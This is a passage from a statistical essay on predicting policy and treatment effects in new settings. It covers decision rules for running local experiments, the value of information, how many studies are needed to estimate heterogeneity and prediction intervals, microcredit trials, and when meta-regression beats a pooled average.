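A government with a prediction can act on it or run its own experiment first. Dehejia and colleagues propose a rule for this choice. The government sets a critical effect $c^*$ and computes a 95% prediction interval for its own population:

$$\hat\tau \pm q\,\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{intrinsic}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{estimation}}^2}.$$

If $c^*$ lies inside the interval, the government runs an experiment. If the whole interval lies above $c^*$, it adopts the programme without one, and if the whole interval lies below, it rejects the programme.

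The 2018 version of the paper prints this formula without the square root. That must be a slip, because the sum of the variances is in squared units. Leaving out the root would change the result a lot. For fifty samples in the earlier example, the interval would run from 0.038 to 0.042, and a government using that formula would almost never run an experiment.

For this exercise, Dehejia and colleagues use a heterogeneity model instead of copying the result of one earlier census. They fit a regression with individual covariates, context covariates and their interactions, and use LASSO to drop terms that do not improve predictions. To find the width of the interval, they leave out each reference census in turn, predict its effect and model how the squared error depends on the covariates.

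One step in this procedure could make the intervals too narrow. Dehejia and colleagues model the logarithm of the squared error and then convert the result back. If the errors are normally distributed and the analyst makes no correction, this gives only about 28% of the true variance, and the intervals are about half as wide as they should be. The paper mentions no correction, but Dehejia and colleagues may have made one, since they report that the intervals almost always contain the measured effect. If they did not, the correct intervals would be wider and the case for new experiments even stronger.

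They then applied the rule to the effect on fertility with a critical effect of zero, which tests only whether the effect is positive. Even with over 100 reference samples and about 10 million women, the rule still required new experiments. By then the estimation error was close to zero, but the intrinsic variation was still large compared with the effects.

This obstacle is hard to remove. An interval excludes zero only if the prediction is at least about two typical errors from zero. In the earlier example, where $t = 0.03$ and the mean effect is 0.04, the predicted effect would have to exceed 0.059 even with unlimited samples. A prediction of 0.04 would be enough only if covariates explained about 54% of the variance in true effects. Dehejia and colleagues likewise conclude that narrower intervals require more covariate data or better use of the existing covariates.

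The same study therefore describes predictions as reliable after about 50 samples, yet finds that more than 100 may not be enough to settle whether an effect is positive. These findings are compatible because they use different standards. Errors in the accumulation test stayed within a fairly narrow range, but the decision rule requires near-certainty about an individual country.

### Weighing the cost of an experiment

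Under the 95% rule, a government skips the experiment only if it is at least 97.5% sure whether the treatment effect is above or below the critical effect. This threshold stays the same regardless of the size of the population or the cost of the experiment. That is a problem because a government can be quite unsure about an effect and still lose less by guessing than by paying to find out. Dehejia and colleagues acknowledge that their rule simplifies a fuller decision analysis.

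Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026), in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, work out what threshold for statistical evidence would make sense when experiments cost money. In their model, a researcher has one estimate of a programme's effect and can recommend adopting it, rejecting it or paying for a second study. Regret is the welfare lost by not knowing the true effect from the start. The researcher chooses the rule with the smallest expected regret in the worst case, so they don't have to assume how likely different effects are.

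The best rule is still to compare the estimate with its standard error, but the threshold falls as the second study becomes more expensive. If the two studies are equally precise, the conventional threshold of 1.96 is right only when the second costs about 0.15% of the standard error, measured in the same welfare units as the effect, and few experiments cost so little relative to the welfare at stake.

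Epanomeritakis and Viviano also calculate a break-even cost for 42 evaluations of unconditional cash transfers. For a programme that distributes \$10 million, the median is about \$3,500, but the mean is about \$309,000 because the effects of a few programmes are very uncertain. In Bangladesh, the estimated effect is 1.09 standard errors from zero, so a 95% interval includes zero and the fixed rule would call for an experiment. The break-even cost there is about \$198,000, so a second study costing \$500,000 would not be worth running. At that price, a study would be worth running for only three of the 42 programmes.

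This analysis concerns a second study of the same programme in the same place. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) includes a case closer to the problem here, in which a decision-maker has studies of two populations and must decide whether to adopt a policy in a third. The decision-maker can put a limit on how far the effect in each study differs from the effect in the third population. Someone using a rule based on regret would adopt the policy whenever someone using a significance test would, and sometimes when the person using the test would not.

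The Bayesian alternative is to assign probabilities to the possible effects in the target and compare the expected benefit of an experiment with its cost. Suppose a job programme costs \$200 per person and each additional person in work is worth \$10,000, so the critical effect is 0.02. Fifty reference samples give a prediction of 0.04 with a typical error of $v = 0.030$. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the programme has a 75% chance of being worthwhile.

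A government that had to decide now would adopt it, for an expected gain of \$200 per person. Knowing the true effect would let the government avoid a loss in the other 25% of cases. On average, this knowledge is worth

$$v\,\big[\phi(z) - z\,(1-\Phi(z))\big], \qquad z = \frac{0.04 - 0.02}{v},$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The result is 0.0046 in units of the effect, or about \$46 per person. A real experiment with a standard error of 0.01 would be worth slightly less, about \$42.

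Suppose such an experiment costs \$500,000. It would be worth about \$42,000 to a town with 1,000 eligible people and about \$4.2 million to a city with 100,000. The town should therefore adopt the programme without an experiment, while the city should run one unless the delay is too costly. Under the 95% rule, both would run the experiment, because the interval from −0.02 to 0.10 contains 0.02.

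The calculation also shows that running more experiments elsewhere does little to replace a local one. Knowing the local effect is worth about \$70 per person with two reference samples, \$46 with fifty and \$45 with an unlimited number.

Analysts can greatly undervalue a new trial if they use only the mean effect and not the predicted effect in a new setting. *Accounting for Heterogeneity in Relative Treatment Effects* (Welton, Soares and colleagues, 2015) examines 17 trials of immunoglobulin, a blood product, for severe sepsis. It estimates how much British patients and the health service would gain from knowing the treatment's effect exactly. The estimate is £148 million if British intensive care matches the average trial setting, but £718 million if the effect there can differ from the average as the trial effects differ from one another. The estimated cost per year of healthy life hardly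 changes, rising from about £15,500 to £16,200. *Meta-analysis of randomized phase II trials to inform subsequent phase III decisions* similarly advises researchers considering a large trial to look at the predicted effect in that trial, because it may be very different from the average.

The main weakness of the Bayesian approach is that the answer depends on the assumed distribution of effects. Welton and colleagues obtain values from £174 million to more than £1 billion, depending on which trial features they adjust for. With only one or two experiments, the analyst must base most of the distribution on judgement.

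Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, warn against simply using the result of a small pilot. They imagine one with 200 patients in which 94% of the treated group and 90% of the control group survive. The estimated effect is 0.04, but the standard error is also 0.04, so anything from −0.04 to 0.12 would fit the data. They suggest starting from the effect when the treatment works as intended, then allowing for people whom it helps less or not at all. Their default for medical and social programmes is an average effect of about a quarter of that initial figure.

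Epanomeritakis and Viviano offer a compromise for analysts who only partly trust their assumed distribution. The analyst chooses a weight between 0, which gives the worst-case rule, and 1, which gives the Bayesian rule. With a weight of 0.5, the combined rule keeps at least half of the Bayesian rule's average advantage and has at most half of its additional worst-case regret.

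## How many studies it takes to measure how much effects vary

The prediction intervals and decision rules above depend on $t$, the standard deviation of true effects between contexts. The examples assumed a value for $t$, such as 0.03, but in practice an analyst has to estimate it, usually from the same few studies used to estimate the mean effect.

Analysts usually measure how much effects vary with random-effects meta-analysis, which combines several studies. It uses the same model as the pooled average, in which true effects vary around a mean $\mu$ with variance $t^2$. The estimated mean is a weighted average in which study $k$, with sampling variance $s_k^2$, has weight $1/(s_k^2 + t^2)$, so the analyst needs $t$ even to compute the mean. If $t$ is zero, a study with a hundred times as many participants counts a hundred times as much. If $t$ is large compared with the sampling errors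 $s_k$, all studies count about equally, because even the largest covers only one context.

### Estimating a variance from a few contexts

Suppose that every experiment is so large that it measures the true effect in its context exactly. The natural estimate of $t^2$ is then the sample variance of the $K$ effects. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the standard error of this estimate, as a share of $t^2$ itself, is

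$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{K-1}}.$$

If true effects are normally distributed across studies, the standard error of their estimated variance is 71% of the true variance with five studies, 47% with ten and 20% with fifty. Recruiting more participants per study can't reduce these percentages, because they already assume no sampling noise within each study.

If the estimate of $t$ is 0.03, the 95% confidence interval for $t$ runs from 0.018 to 0.086 with five studies, from 0.021 to 0.055 with ten and from 0.025 to 0.037 with fifty. The five-study interval is too wide for most decisions. If the mean effect is 0.04, the effect is positive in almost 99% of contexts when $t$ is 0.018, but in only about two thirds of them when $t$ is 0.086.

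With fifty contexts and little sampling noise, the standard error of $t$ is about a tenth of its value. This is some justification for a target of fifty, though not the one given in the census study.

Sampling noise makes the problem harder. The estimates then vary with variance $t^2 + s^2$, and the analyst has to subtract $s^2$ to recover $t^2$. If all studies are equally noisy, the relative standard error becomes

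$$\left(1 + \frac{s^2}{t^2}\right)\sqrt{\frac{2}{K-1}}.$$

Meta-analysts call the share of the total variance that comes from true differences $I^2$. When $I^2$ is 30%, the term in brackets is 3.3, and fifty studies give a relative standard error of 67%. It would take about 545 such studies to match the precision of fifty noiseless ones.

The subtraction is also why many meta-analyses find no heterogeneity. By chance, the estimates sometimes differ less than we would expect from sampling noise alone. The subtraction then gives a negative number, and since a variance can't be negative, the standard methods set it to zero. The last column of the table gives the probability of a zero estimate when the true $I^2$ is 30% and the studies are equally precise.

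| Studies | Relative standard error of the variance, no sampling noise | Chance of estimating zero when $I^2$ is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 71% | 41% |
| 10 | 47% | 29% |
| 15 | 38% | 22% |
| 30 | 26% | 12% |
| 50 | 20% | 5.5% |

An estimate of zero variation from a few studies is therefore weak evidence that effects are the same everywhere. *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (Noma and Schwarzer, 2026) reanalyses six trials of vitamin K antagonists, drugs that prevent strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. The estimated variance of the log odds ratio across trials is 0.000, but its confidence interval extends to 0.667. If the variance were that high, the odds ratio in a typical context would differ from the average by a factor of more than two.

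### The standard interval and its weak spot

The prediction interval of Higgins and colleagues allows for uncertainty about $t$ only through the multiplier $q$, which is 12.7 with three studies, 3.2 with five, 2.3 with ten and 2.0 with fifty. If the analyst knew $t$, a multiplier of 1.96 would be enough.

With three studies, the multiplier is so large that the interval for a new context is rarely useful. With somewhat more studies, the interval is often too narrow, because the multiplier can't correct for a $\hat t$ of zero. The interval then reflects only the standard error of the mean and is almost as narrow as the confidence interval for the average.

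In one scenario that Mátrai and colleagues simulate, there are 30 studies of 100 people each, with a true variance of 0.2 between studies and a sampling variance of about 0.4 within each. If the estimated between-study variance is zero, the 95% interval extends about $2.05 \times \sqrt{0.4/30} = 0.24$ to each side of the mean. The true effects have a standard deviation of 0.45, so the interval covers only about 40% of them. The simulated coverages do have a second peak near 40%.

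The full simulation has 3,024 scenarios, which vary the number of studies from 3 to 100, the study sizes, the amount of heterogeneity and the shape of the distribution of true effects. For most methods, the researchers generated 5,000 meta-analyses per scenario. On average, the standard interval covers nearly 100% of true effects with three studies, then falls below 95% as the number of studies grows. When $I^2$ is about 70%, average coverage is close to 95% from about 15 studies. When $I^2$ is about a third, coverage is still two to three percentage points below 95% with 100 studies.

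Kronthaler and Held (2025), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method*, find the same pattern in a separate simulation. They generate 4,000 meta-analyses in each of 120 scenarios, using 3, 5, 10, 20 or 50 studies and sometimes making one or two much larger than the rest. When heterogeneity is 30% or 60% of the total variance, the standard prediction interval's coverage is too high with three studies and too low with five to fifty. At 90%, the interval performs well with five or more studies. High heterogeneity is easy to detect, although it makes the intervals wide.

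### Allowing for many possible spreads

Newer methods do not rely on a single estimate of $t$. The procedure of Noma and Schwarzer has four steps:

1. Draw a value of $t^2$ at random from its confidence distribution, which summarises the confidence intervals for $t^2$ at every level.
2. Draw a value for the mean effect, given that $t^2$.
3. Draw the effect in a new context from a normal distribution with that mean and variance.
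4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the new effects as the interval.

Even if the best estimate of $t^2$ is zero, many of the draws are larger, so the interval still allows for effects that vary between studies. An earlier bootstrap method by Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa works similarly but handles the uncertainty about the mean differently. Kronthaler and Held draw the mean from a distribution they get by adding up the studies' p-values, so the interval can extend further on one side when the study estimates do.

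All three methods have roughly the right average coverage with very few studies. In simulations by Mátrai and colleagues, the bootstrap's coverage stays near 95% even with three to five studies. Coverage for Kronthaler and Held's method is typically close to 95% with more than three. Noma and Schwarzer tested their method with 4 to 20 studies and found that its coverage was generally at or above the bootstrap's. It was slightly too high in some cases with few studies and little heterogeneity.

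Kronthaler and Held also tested a version of their method that uses a single estimate of $t$. Its coverage was often below 80% with three studies and approached 95% only with fifty studies and high heterogeneity. Since the rest of the method was the same, most of the shortfall must come from treating the estimated spread as if it were known.

With fewer studies, a prediction interval must be wider to have correct coverage. If effects are normally distributed and there is no sampling noise, we can calculate exactly how much wider. Compared with the range that contains the middle 95% of effects, a correct prediction interval is on average 125% wider with three studies, 46% wider with five, 18% wider with ten, 11% wider with fifteen and 3% wider with fifty. The same calculation gives 28% for seven studies, close to the 30% that Mátrai and colleagues found for both the bootstrap and the standard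 interval in a simulation with seven fairly noisy studies and an $I^2$ of 71%. In Kronthaler and Held's simulation, the different methods also give intervals of similar widths by fifty studies, so the choice between them matters mainly when there are few studies.

In two examples from Noma and Schwarzer, the wider interval leads to the same conclusion as the standard one. In six trials of intravenous iron for heart failure, patients given iron had about a fifth lower risk on average. The standard prediction interval for the risk ratio in a new setting is 0.58 to 1.14, and the new method gives 0.49 to 1.20, about 35% wider on the logarithmic scale. Both include 1, so the treatment might not help in the next setting. In the six trials of vitamin K antagonists, the average odds ratio for stroke is about 0.37. The standard interval is 0.24 to 0.59, and the new one is 0.20 to 0.77. Both are entirely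 below 1. Six trials can therefore be enough to predict that a treatment will help somewhere new, if its average benefit is large compared with any plausible spread in its effects.

From seven trials of corticosteroids for patients in hospital with Covid-19, Kronthaler and Held estimate a between-trial variance of 0.03 in the log odds ratio of death, with a confidence interval from 0.00 to 2.13. The chance that the treatment has no benefit or does harm in a new setting is 9% under the standard method and 26% under their full method. Part of the increase comes from uncertainty about this variance, but their way of combining the trials also gives a smaller average benefit, which by itself raises the chance to 18%.

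### How many studies before reporting an interval?

Published recommendations vary widely. Mátrai and colleagues cite four earlier sources that set the minimum for a usable prediction interval at three, four or five studies, in some cases with conditions such as studies of similar size. They themselves advise against reporting one with fewer than 15 studies, and recommend at least 30 if $I^2$ is below 50%.

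Much of the disagreement is about what an interval should guarantee. The lower thresholds are based mainly on average coverage, which the newer methods achieve with a handful of studies. The higher thresholds are stricter because individual intervals can still be far too wide or too narrow.

A tolerance interval addresses this problem. It covers at least 95% of true effects with a stated confidence, for instance in 95% of the meta-analyses that use the method. If true effects are normally distributed and measured without noise, the interval extends 5.1 estimated standard deviations to each side of the mean with five studies, 3.4 with ten and 2.4 with fifty, compared with about 3.0, 2.4 and 2.0 for a prediction interval. A government that wants this stronger guarantee from five studies will rarely get an interval narrow enough to use.

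The shortage of studies also affects a well-known finding about medical evidence. IntHout and colleagues recalculated 479 meta-analyses with statistically significant average effects and found that 72% had a prediction interval that included the possibility of no effect. Mátrai and colleagues point out that the median meta-analysis in this collection had only four studies, so most of the intervals were probably wider than the true range of effects. With four studies, the multiplier $q$ is 4.3, more than twice what it would be if the spread were known. The 72% figure therefore doesn't establish that most treatments fail in some settings.

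### Borrowing the spread from other treatments

Most treatments will never have 15 trials, let alone 50. A Bayesian analyst can supplement the few that exist with a prior for $t$, a probability distribution that describes which spreads are plausible before seeing the data. The prior can be based on how much effects varied in past meta-analyses of other treatments.

*Empirical prior distributions for treatment-by-subgroup interaction heterogeneity in random-effects meta-analysis* (Panaro, Röver and Friede, 2026) derives priors from 3,062 meta-analyses in the Cochrane database of medical reviews. The median meta-analysis contains only two or three studies, depending on the type of outcome, so hardly any provides enough data to estimate its own $t$ with useful precision. The researchers add a level to the model by assuming that the values of $t$ in different meta-analyses follow a common distribution,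 such as the positive half of a normal curve. They estimate its scale from all the meta-analyses with the same type of outcome. The resulting distribution serves as the prior for the next treatment.

For odds ratios, the prior's scale is 0.4, which puts the median of $t$ at 0.27 on the logarithmic scale and gives $t$ a 5% chance of exceeding 0.78. With this prior and six trials, an analyst no longer has to choose between a spread of exactly zero and a confidence interval that includes implausibly large values.

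The borrowed cases may not be comparable to the new treatment. Using this prior means assuming that we have no reason to expect the new treatment's effects to vary more than those of the old ones. That may be reasonable for another drug in the same class, but it is more doubtful for a job-training programme, whose content and delivery change from town to town much more than a pill does.

Even within medicine, a prior depends heavily on which past meta-analyses it is based on. Panaro and colleagues compare their priors with a set made for IQWiG, the German institute that assesses medical treatments, from a more specific collection of meta-analyses. For odds ratios, the IQWiG prior has a scale of 0.2, half that of their own. At the median of the wider prior, 95% of contexts have an odds ratio within a factor of 1.7 of the average, compared with 1.3 at the median of the narrower one. For hazard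 ratios, which compare how quickly events such as deaths occur, the two scales differ by a factor of three.

Two studies barely change either prior, so the resulting estimate of heterogeneity mostly reflects the prior, though with enough studies the data would override it. In *The Quantification of Replicability*, Alongi, Altoè and Parmigiani (2026) construct two pairs of studies with 25 observations each. The estimates are 1.0 and −0.11 in one pair and 0.79 and 0.39 in the other. The prior mean for $t$ is 0.57 in both cases, and the posterior mean is 0.60 for the pair that seems to disagree and 0.49 for the pair that seems to agree.

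A reasonable precaution is to repeat the analysis with two or three defensible priors. If the decision changes with the prior, there are too few studies to settle it, and the analyst should say that the decision depends on a judgement about which past treatments are similar.

### Seven microcredit trials and an eighth site

Microcredit means small loans to poor households, often to start or expand a business. By early 2015, researchers had published seven randomised trials of expanded access to microcredit, in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Mongolia, Morocco and the Philippines. Meager (2019) analysed them together in *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions* to estimate the average effect, its variation between sites and the likely effect at the next site.

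The analysis uses a Bayesian hierarchical model, a random-effects meta-analysis with priors for its unknown quantities. Meager fitted it to the data on individual households instead of the published averages. The model also adjusts the estimate for each site towards the overall mean, and the adjustment is larger for noisier sites. In Mongolia, the effect on business profits is very precisely estimated and close to zero. In the Philippines, it could be anywhere from −\$12 to \$71 per fortnight even after the adjustment. (All amounts are in dollars adjusted for differences in prices between countries.)

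Across the seven sites, access to microcredit raised profits by an estimated \$7 per fortnight, with a 95% interval from −\$3 to \$24. Households without the additional access earned about \$95 on average. Meager concludes that the loans are unlikely to transform poor households' lives but that there is little evidence of general harm.

Meager finds that about 60% of the variation among the seven sites' estimates is sampling noise, averaged over six outcomes and several ways of measuring that share. The estimates therefore differ more than the true effects do. Pritchett and Sandefur had earlier taken the large differences between the estimates as a sign that the results carry over poorly from one country to another.

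The size of the remaining variation is much less certain. An earlier version of the paper, *Understanding the Impact of Microcredit Expansions* (Meager, 2016), includes the full results for $t$, the spread of true effects on profits. The median estimate is \$7.70, with a 95% interval from \$1.70 to \$27. If $t$ were \$1.70, nearly all sites would have effects within about \$3 of the average, but if it were \$27, effects could differ from the average by more than \$50.

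The prior has some influence here too, since it puts the median of $t$ at \$10, not far from the final \$7.70. But the data clearly contribute as well. The seven trials reduce the chance that $t$ exceeds \$27 from 22% under the prior to 2.5%, and for spending on temptation goods, the same prior leads to a final median of only \$1.30. Meager answers critics of estimating a variance from seven points by noting that the alternative is to use none and assume a value with certainty.

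Meager gives a 95% prediction interval of −\$16 to \$40 per fortnight for the effect on profits at the eighth site. There is about a one-in-four chance that the effect is negative and the same chance that it exceeds \$11. A simple regression that pools all the households and assumes one common effect gives a range of −\$2 to \$17, about a third as wide, so a government that relied on it would be far too confident about what to expect.

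Some of the uncertainty depends on who receives the loans. Among households that had no business before, the effect on profits is close to zero at every site. Most of the variation comes from the 27% of households that already had a business. Their results are better on average but differ greatly between sites. So the trials support a fairly precise prediction at the eighth site for households without a previous business, and a very imprecise one for households with one. The trials can't establish which features of a site matter, because there are at least as many candidate features as sites.

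The prediction also assumes that the eighth site resembles the first seven. Meager warns that the results may not apply to places where nobody could plausibly have run a randomised trial. The seven programmes also differed from one another. Five opened new branches, while those in Bosnia and the Philippines lent to borderline applicants. Annual interest rates ranged from 12% in Ethiopia to 100% in Mexico. Morduch (2020) argues that researchers learned less than they had hoped from such trials, taken together, about whether to start similar banks elsewhere.

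More trials would help, but perhaps less than one might expect. Suppose the true spread is \$9, the average effect is \$7, and each trial's sampling noise is about as large as that spread. With fifty trials, the 95% prediction interval for the next site would run from about −\$11 to \$25. That would rule out most of the very large effects that seven trials leave open, but a government still would not know whether profits would rise.

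## How many contexts it takes to learn why effects differ

The council of Denholm can use the spread of true effects to estimate how far its own effect could lie from the average, but not in which direction. To predict the direction, an analyst needs a heterogeneity model, which can improve predictions but often makes them worse when there are data from only a few contexts.

### Ways to model the effect

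The most common heterogeneity model is a meta-regression. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the Cochrane Handbook for authors of medical reviews, describe it as a regression in which the outcome is a study's effect estimate and the explanatory variables are characteristics of the study. For context $k$, the model is

$$\hat\tau_k = \alpha + \beta_1 V_{k1} + \dots + \beta_p V_{kp} + u_k + e_k,$$

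where the $V$s are $p$ context covariates, $u_k$ is the part of the true effect that they leave unexplained, and $e_k$ is sampling noise. Without covariates, this is an ordinary random-effects meta-analysis.

A multilevel model uses data on individuals instead of one estimate per study, so the effect can depend on both individual and context covariates. The effect in each context still has its own unexplained part. Meager's model of microcredit is a multilevel model, but it uses no context covariates to explain the differences between sites.

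In both models, the analyst has to choose the covariates. The lasso, which Dehejia and colleagues used for their decision rule, automates part of this choice. It fits a regression with many candidate terms but adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute sizes, so a coefficient that hardly improves the fit becomes exactly zero. When they applied the lasso to the census data, it dropped most interaction terms, and the terms it kept mostly involved context covariates.

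Regression trees don't assume that the effect changes in a straight line with each covariate. A tree might split towns into those with unemployment above and below 6%, split each group again by another covariate, and use the average effect in the target town's group as the prediction. Single trees are unstable, so Bayesian additive regression trees (BART) add up many small trees and use priors to keep each one's contribution small.

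This flexibility helps little when there are few contexts. *Variable selection in linear mixed model meta-regression with suspected interaction effects* (Igelmann, Lorenz and Pauly, 2026) simulated meta-analyses in which the effect depended on combinations of covariates. When those interactions were strictly linear, linear methods found them best. Trees tended to miss interactions when there were few studies, and became competitive only as the number of studies grew.

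### One observation per context

For a context covariate, the sample size is the number of contexts, however many people each one contains. Suppose an analyst uses all 11.8 million women in the census study to estimate how the effect on fertility changes with national income. A regression that treats the women as independent gives a standard error of about 0.0003 for the change per standard deviation of income. But if the true effects have a spread of 0.025 that income does not explain, the standard error can't be smaller than $0.025/\sqrt{142}$, or about 0.002, which is seven times as large.

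*Learning About and From a Distribution of Program Impacts Using Multisite Trials* (Raudenbush and Bloom, 2015) describes a trial that randomises people within each of many sites as "a fleet of randomized experiments". The number of sites varies greatly among its examples, which include Moving to Opportunity, a housing experiment in five American cities, and the Head Start Impact Study, which took place in 350 preschool centres. Researchers could use the 350 centres to look for features of a centre that change the effect, but they can learn very little from five cities about which features of a city matter.

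### When a model beats the pooled average

Every covariate in a model has a coefficient that the analyst must estimate, and errors in the coefficients become errors in the prediction. We can work out when this cost exceeds the benefit. Let $v^2$ be the variance of measured effects between contexts, and let $R^2$ be the share of it that the covariates truly explain. If we use the pooled average of $K$ contexts to predict the measured effect in a new one, the expected squared error is

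$$v^2\left(1+\frac{1}{K}\right).$$

For a regression fitted by ordinary least squares, we need a result that Leo Breiman and David Freedman published in 1983. Duraisamy (2021), in *'Basic' Generalization Error Bounds for Least Squares Regression with Well-specified Models*, derives it for $n$ observations and $m$ normally distributed covariates. Estimating the coefficients multiplies the expected squared error by $(n-1)/(n-1-m)$. That version has no intercept. Estimating one uses up another observation, so for $K$ contexts and $p$ covariates the expected squared error is

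$$v^2(1-R^2)\left(1+\frac{1}{K}\right)\frac{K-2}{K-p-2}.$$

The factor $1-R^2$ is the benefit of the covariates, and the last fraction is the cost of estimating their coefficients. The regression beats the pooled average only if the product of the two is below 1, which means

$$R^2 > \frac{p}{K-2}.$$

A model with five covariates must explain 63% of the variance if there are ten contexts, but only 10% if there are 54. The table also shows the typical error, as a multiple of the pooled average's error, when five covariates explain 30% of the variance. The last column is for a shrunken model, which the next part explains.

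| Contexts | $R^2$ needed with five covariates | Error of the ordinary regression | Error with the best shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 1.37 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 54 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 142 | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The requirement is much easier to meet with fewer covariates. With ten contexts, a single covariate needs to explain only 13% of the variance. Ten covariates must together explain 56% with twenty contexts and 19% with 54. In the census data, the effect on fertility has a correlation of 0.39 with the logarithm of income per person, so income alone explains about 15% of the variance. A model using only income should predict better than the pooled average once there are about nine contexts, but it would reduce the typical error by only 8% even with unlimited contexts.

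The formula assumes that the effect changes linearly with normally distributed covariates, that the unexplained variance is the same everywhere, and that the target comes from the same population as the reference contexts. The analyst must also choose the covariates before seeing the effects. *Evaluation and selection of models for out-of-sample prediction* (2008) shows that the result also holds for a model that omits some relevant covariates, if all the variables are jointly normal. The influence of the omitted covariates then becomes part of the unexplained variance.

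Sampling noise makes the requirement harder to meet, because $R^2$ is a share of the variance in measured effects, and covariates can't predict the part that is noise. If 30% of that variance comes from true differences, five covariates must explain 32% of the true differences when there are 54 contexts, and 93% when there are 20.

The $R^2$ that software reports is also too high. With ten contexts, five covariates unrelated to the effect produce a reported $R^2$ of 0.56 on average. The reported value would have to be about 0.83 to suggest a true value of 0.63. It is safer to check how well the model predicts effects in contexts left out of the fit.

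*Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to test the formula. They simulated published studies, used them to forecast new ones, and compared a pooled average with a meta-regression on three measured covariates. They also ran a version of each that corrects for publication bias, the tendency for statistically significant results to be published more often. Their 81 scenarios vary the number of studies (20, 50 or 100), the strength of the covariates, the unexplained spread and the severity of publication bias.

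The break-even formula predicts that an average will do better in 30 of these scenarios. In 27 of them, the covariates have no effect in the published studies. The other three have only 20 studies, weak covariates and a large unexplained spread. Measured by root-mean-square error, an average did better in exactly 30 scenarios. Part of this agreement may be luck, because the formula does not account for publication bias or the skewed distribution of effects in the simulation.

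In a real application, a meta-regression that seemed to have enough studies predicted worse than the pooled average. Li and colleagues used 51 published estimates of how strongly infants prefer the speech adults use with babies to forecast 104 new estimates from ManyBabies 1, a project in which many laboratories repeated the experiment. The covariates were the infants' age, the test language and the experimental method, which take about five coefficients, so the meta-regression should have beaten the pooled average if they explained more than 10% of the variance. Its mean absolute error was 0.61 standard deviations, compared with 0.42 for the pooled average. After correction for publication bias, the errors were 0.49 and 0.28.

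A likely reason is that the new studies differed from the old ones. Only four of the published estimates (about 8%) came from infants who heard a non-native language, compared with 56% of the new estimates. The infants in the new studies were also twice as old on average. The model therefore had to apply coefficients based on very few studies to most of the estimates it was predicting. An earlier analysis had also found that age and method did not predict the effect in the published studies.

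### What shrinkage changes

An analyst doesn't have to choose between the full regression and the pooled average. Shrinkage multiplies the estimated coefficients by a number $c$ between 0 and 1. At $c = 0$, the model predicts the average for every target, and at $c = 1$ it is the ordinary regression. Under the same assumptions as before, the best value is

$$c = \frac{R^2}{R^2 + A}, \qquad A = (1-R^2)\,\frac{p}{K-p-2},$$

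where $A$ is the expected squared error that comes from estimating the coefficients, as a share of $v^2$. With ten contexts and five covariates that explain 30% of the variance, $c$ is 0.20, so the model should use only a fifth of each estimated coefficient. With 54 contexts, $c$ is 0.80.

With the best $c$, a model that has any explanatory power beats both the pooled average and the ordinary regression. Shrinkage therefore removes the strict threshold, but it doesn't make sparse data very informative. With ten contexts, the ordinary regression's error is 37% above that of the pooled average, and the best shrinkage brings it to only 3% below. The real gain would be smaller, because the analyst doesn't know $R^2$ and has to estimate $c$ from the same ten contexts.

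The lasso and Bayesian models also shrink coefficients, though not all by the same factor. The lasso does particularly well when only a few covariates matter. It can still keep the wrong ones, especially when two covariates rise and fall together, as income and education do in the census data.

Some models can predict with more covariates than contexts. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (2019) analyses regressions that use the smallest coefficients that fit the data. Their prediction error is highest when the number of covariates is close to the number of samples, and it falls again as more covariates are added. The result applies to settings with a great many features, each of which predicts little by itself. It gives an analyst with twelve towns and ten covariates no reason to use all ten, since the error peaks very close to that point.

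### Ten studies per covariate

Reviewers of medical evidence often follow a simpler guideline. Deeks and colleagues advise against meta-regression with fewer than ten studies in total, and say the typical advice is to have at least ten studies for each characteristic in the model. They warn that even ten may be too few if a characteristic is unevenly distributed, as test language was in the infant studies.

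The handbook cites no source for the guideline. In *Most published meta-regression analyses based on aggregate data suffer from methodological pitfalls*, Geissbühler, Hincapié and colleagues (2021) compare it to the rule of ten events per covariate for logistic and Cox regression, which predict whether or when an event such as a death occurs. They add that ordinary linear regression may need considerably fewer observations, but that nobody knows how far this applies to meta-regression. *An empirical study using permutation-based resampling in meta-regression* also gives reason to doubt the guideline. With only 5 to 6.25 trials per covariate, standard significance tests and tests that reshuffle the data led to the same final models. This is mildly reassuring, but both methods could have selected the wrong covariates.

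Pollerhoff asked a mailing list about such guidelines in 2022, in *rule of thumb miminum number of studies per factor level meta-regression*. The statistician Wolfgang Viechtbauer replied that he knew of no empirical support for this one. He also objected that the handbook does not define the "useful findings" the guideline is supposed to produce, which makes the guideline impossible to evaluate.

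"Enough" contexts could be defined as the number at which the model predicts better than the pooled average, and the break-even formula gives the $R^2$ this requires. With ten contexts per covariate, the required $R^2$ is 0.13 for one covariate and 0.10 for five. With five contexts per covariate, it is 0.33 for one and 0.22 for five. The guideline of ten contexts per covariate is therefore reasonable for prediction if the covariates explain more than about a tenth of the variance. It is too strict for very informative covariates and too lenient for weak ones.

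Getting good evidence that a particular covariate is related to the effect takes many more contexts than using it to improve predictions. If a covariate explains 10% of the variance, an analyst needs about 76 contexts for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, but only 13 for the covariate to improve predictions on average. If it explains 25%, the numbers are about 29 and 7. A covariate can therefore be worth including before the data can establish that it matters, provided the analyst had a good reason to choose it in advance.

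Even a clear relationship may not reveal the cause. Deeks and colleagues give the example of bone marrow transplants for leukaemia, where the age of a sibling donor might seem to affect success. The patient's age probably matters instead, and siblings tend to be close in age. Donor age can still help predict success as long as donors and patients remain similar in age, but a hospital that started choosing younger donors would probably not get better results.

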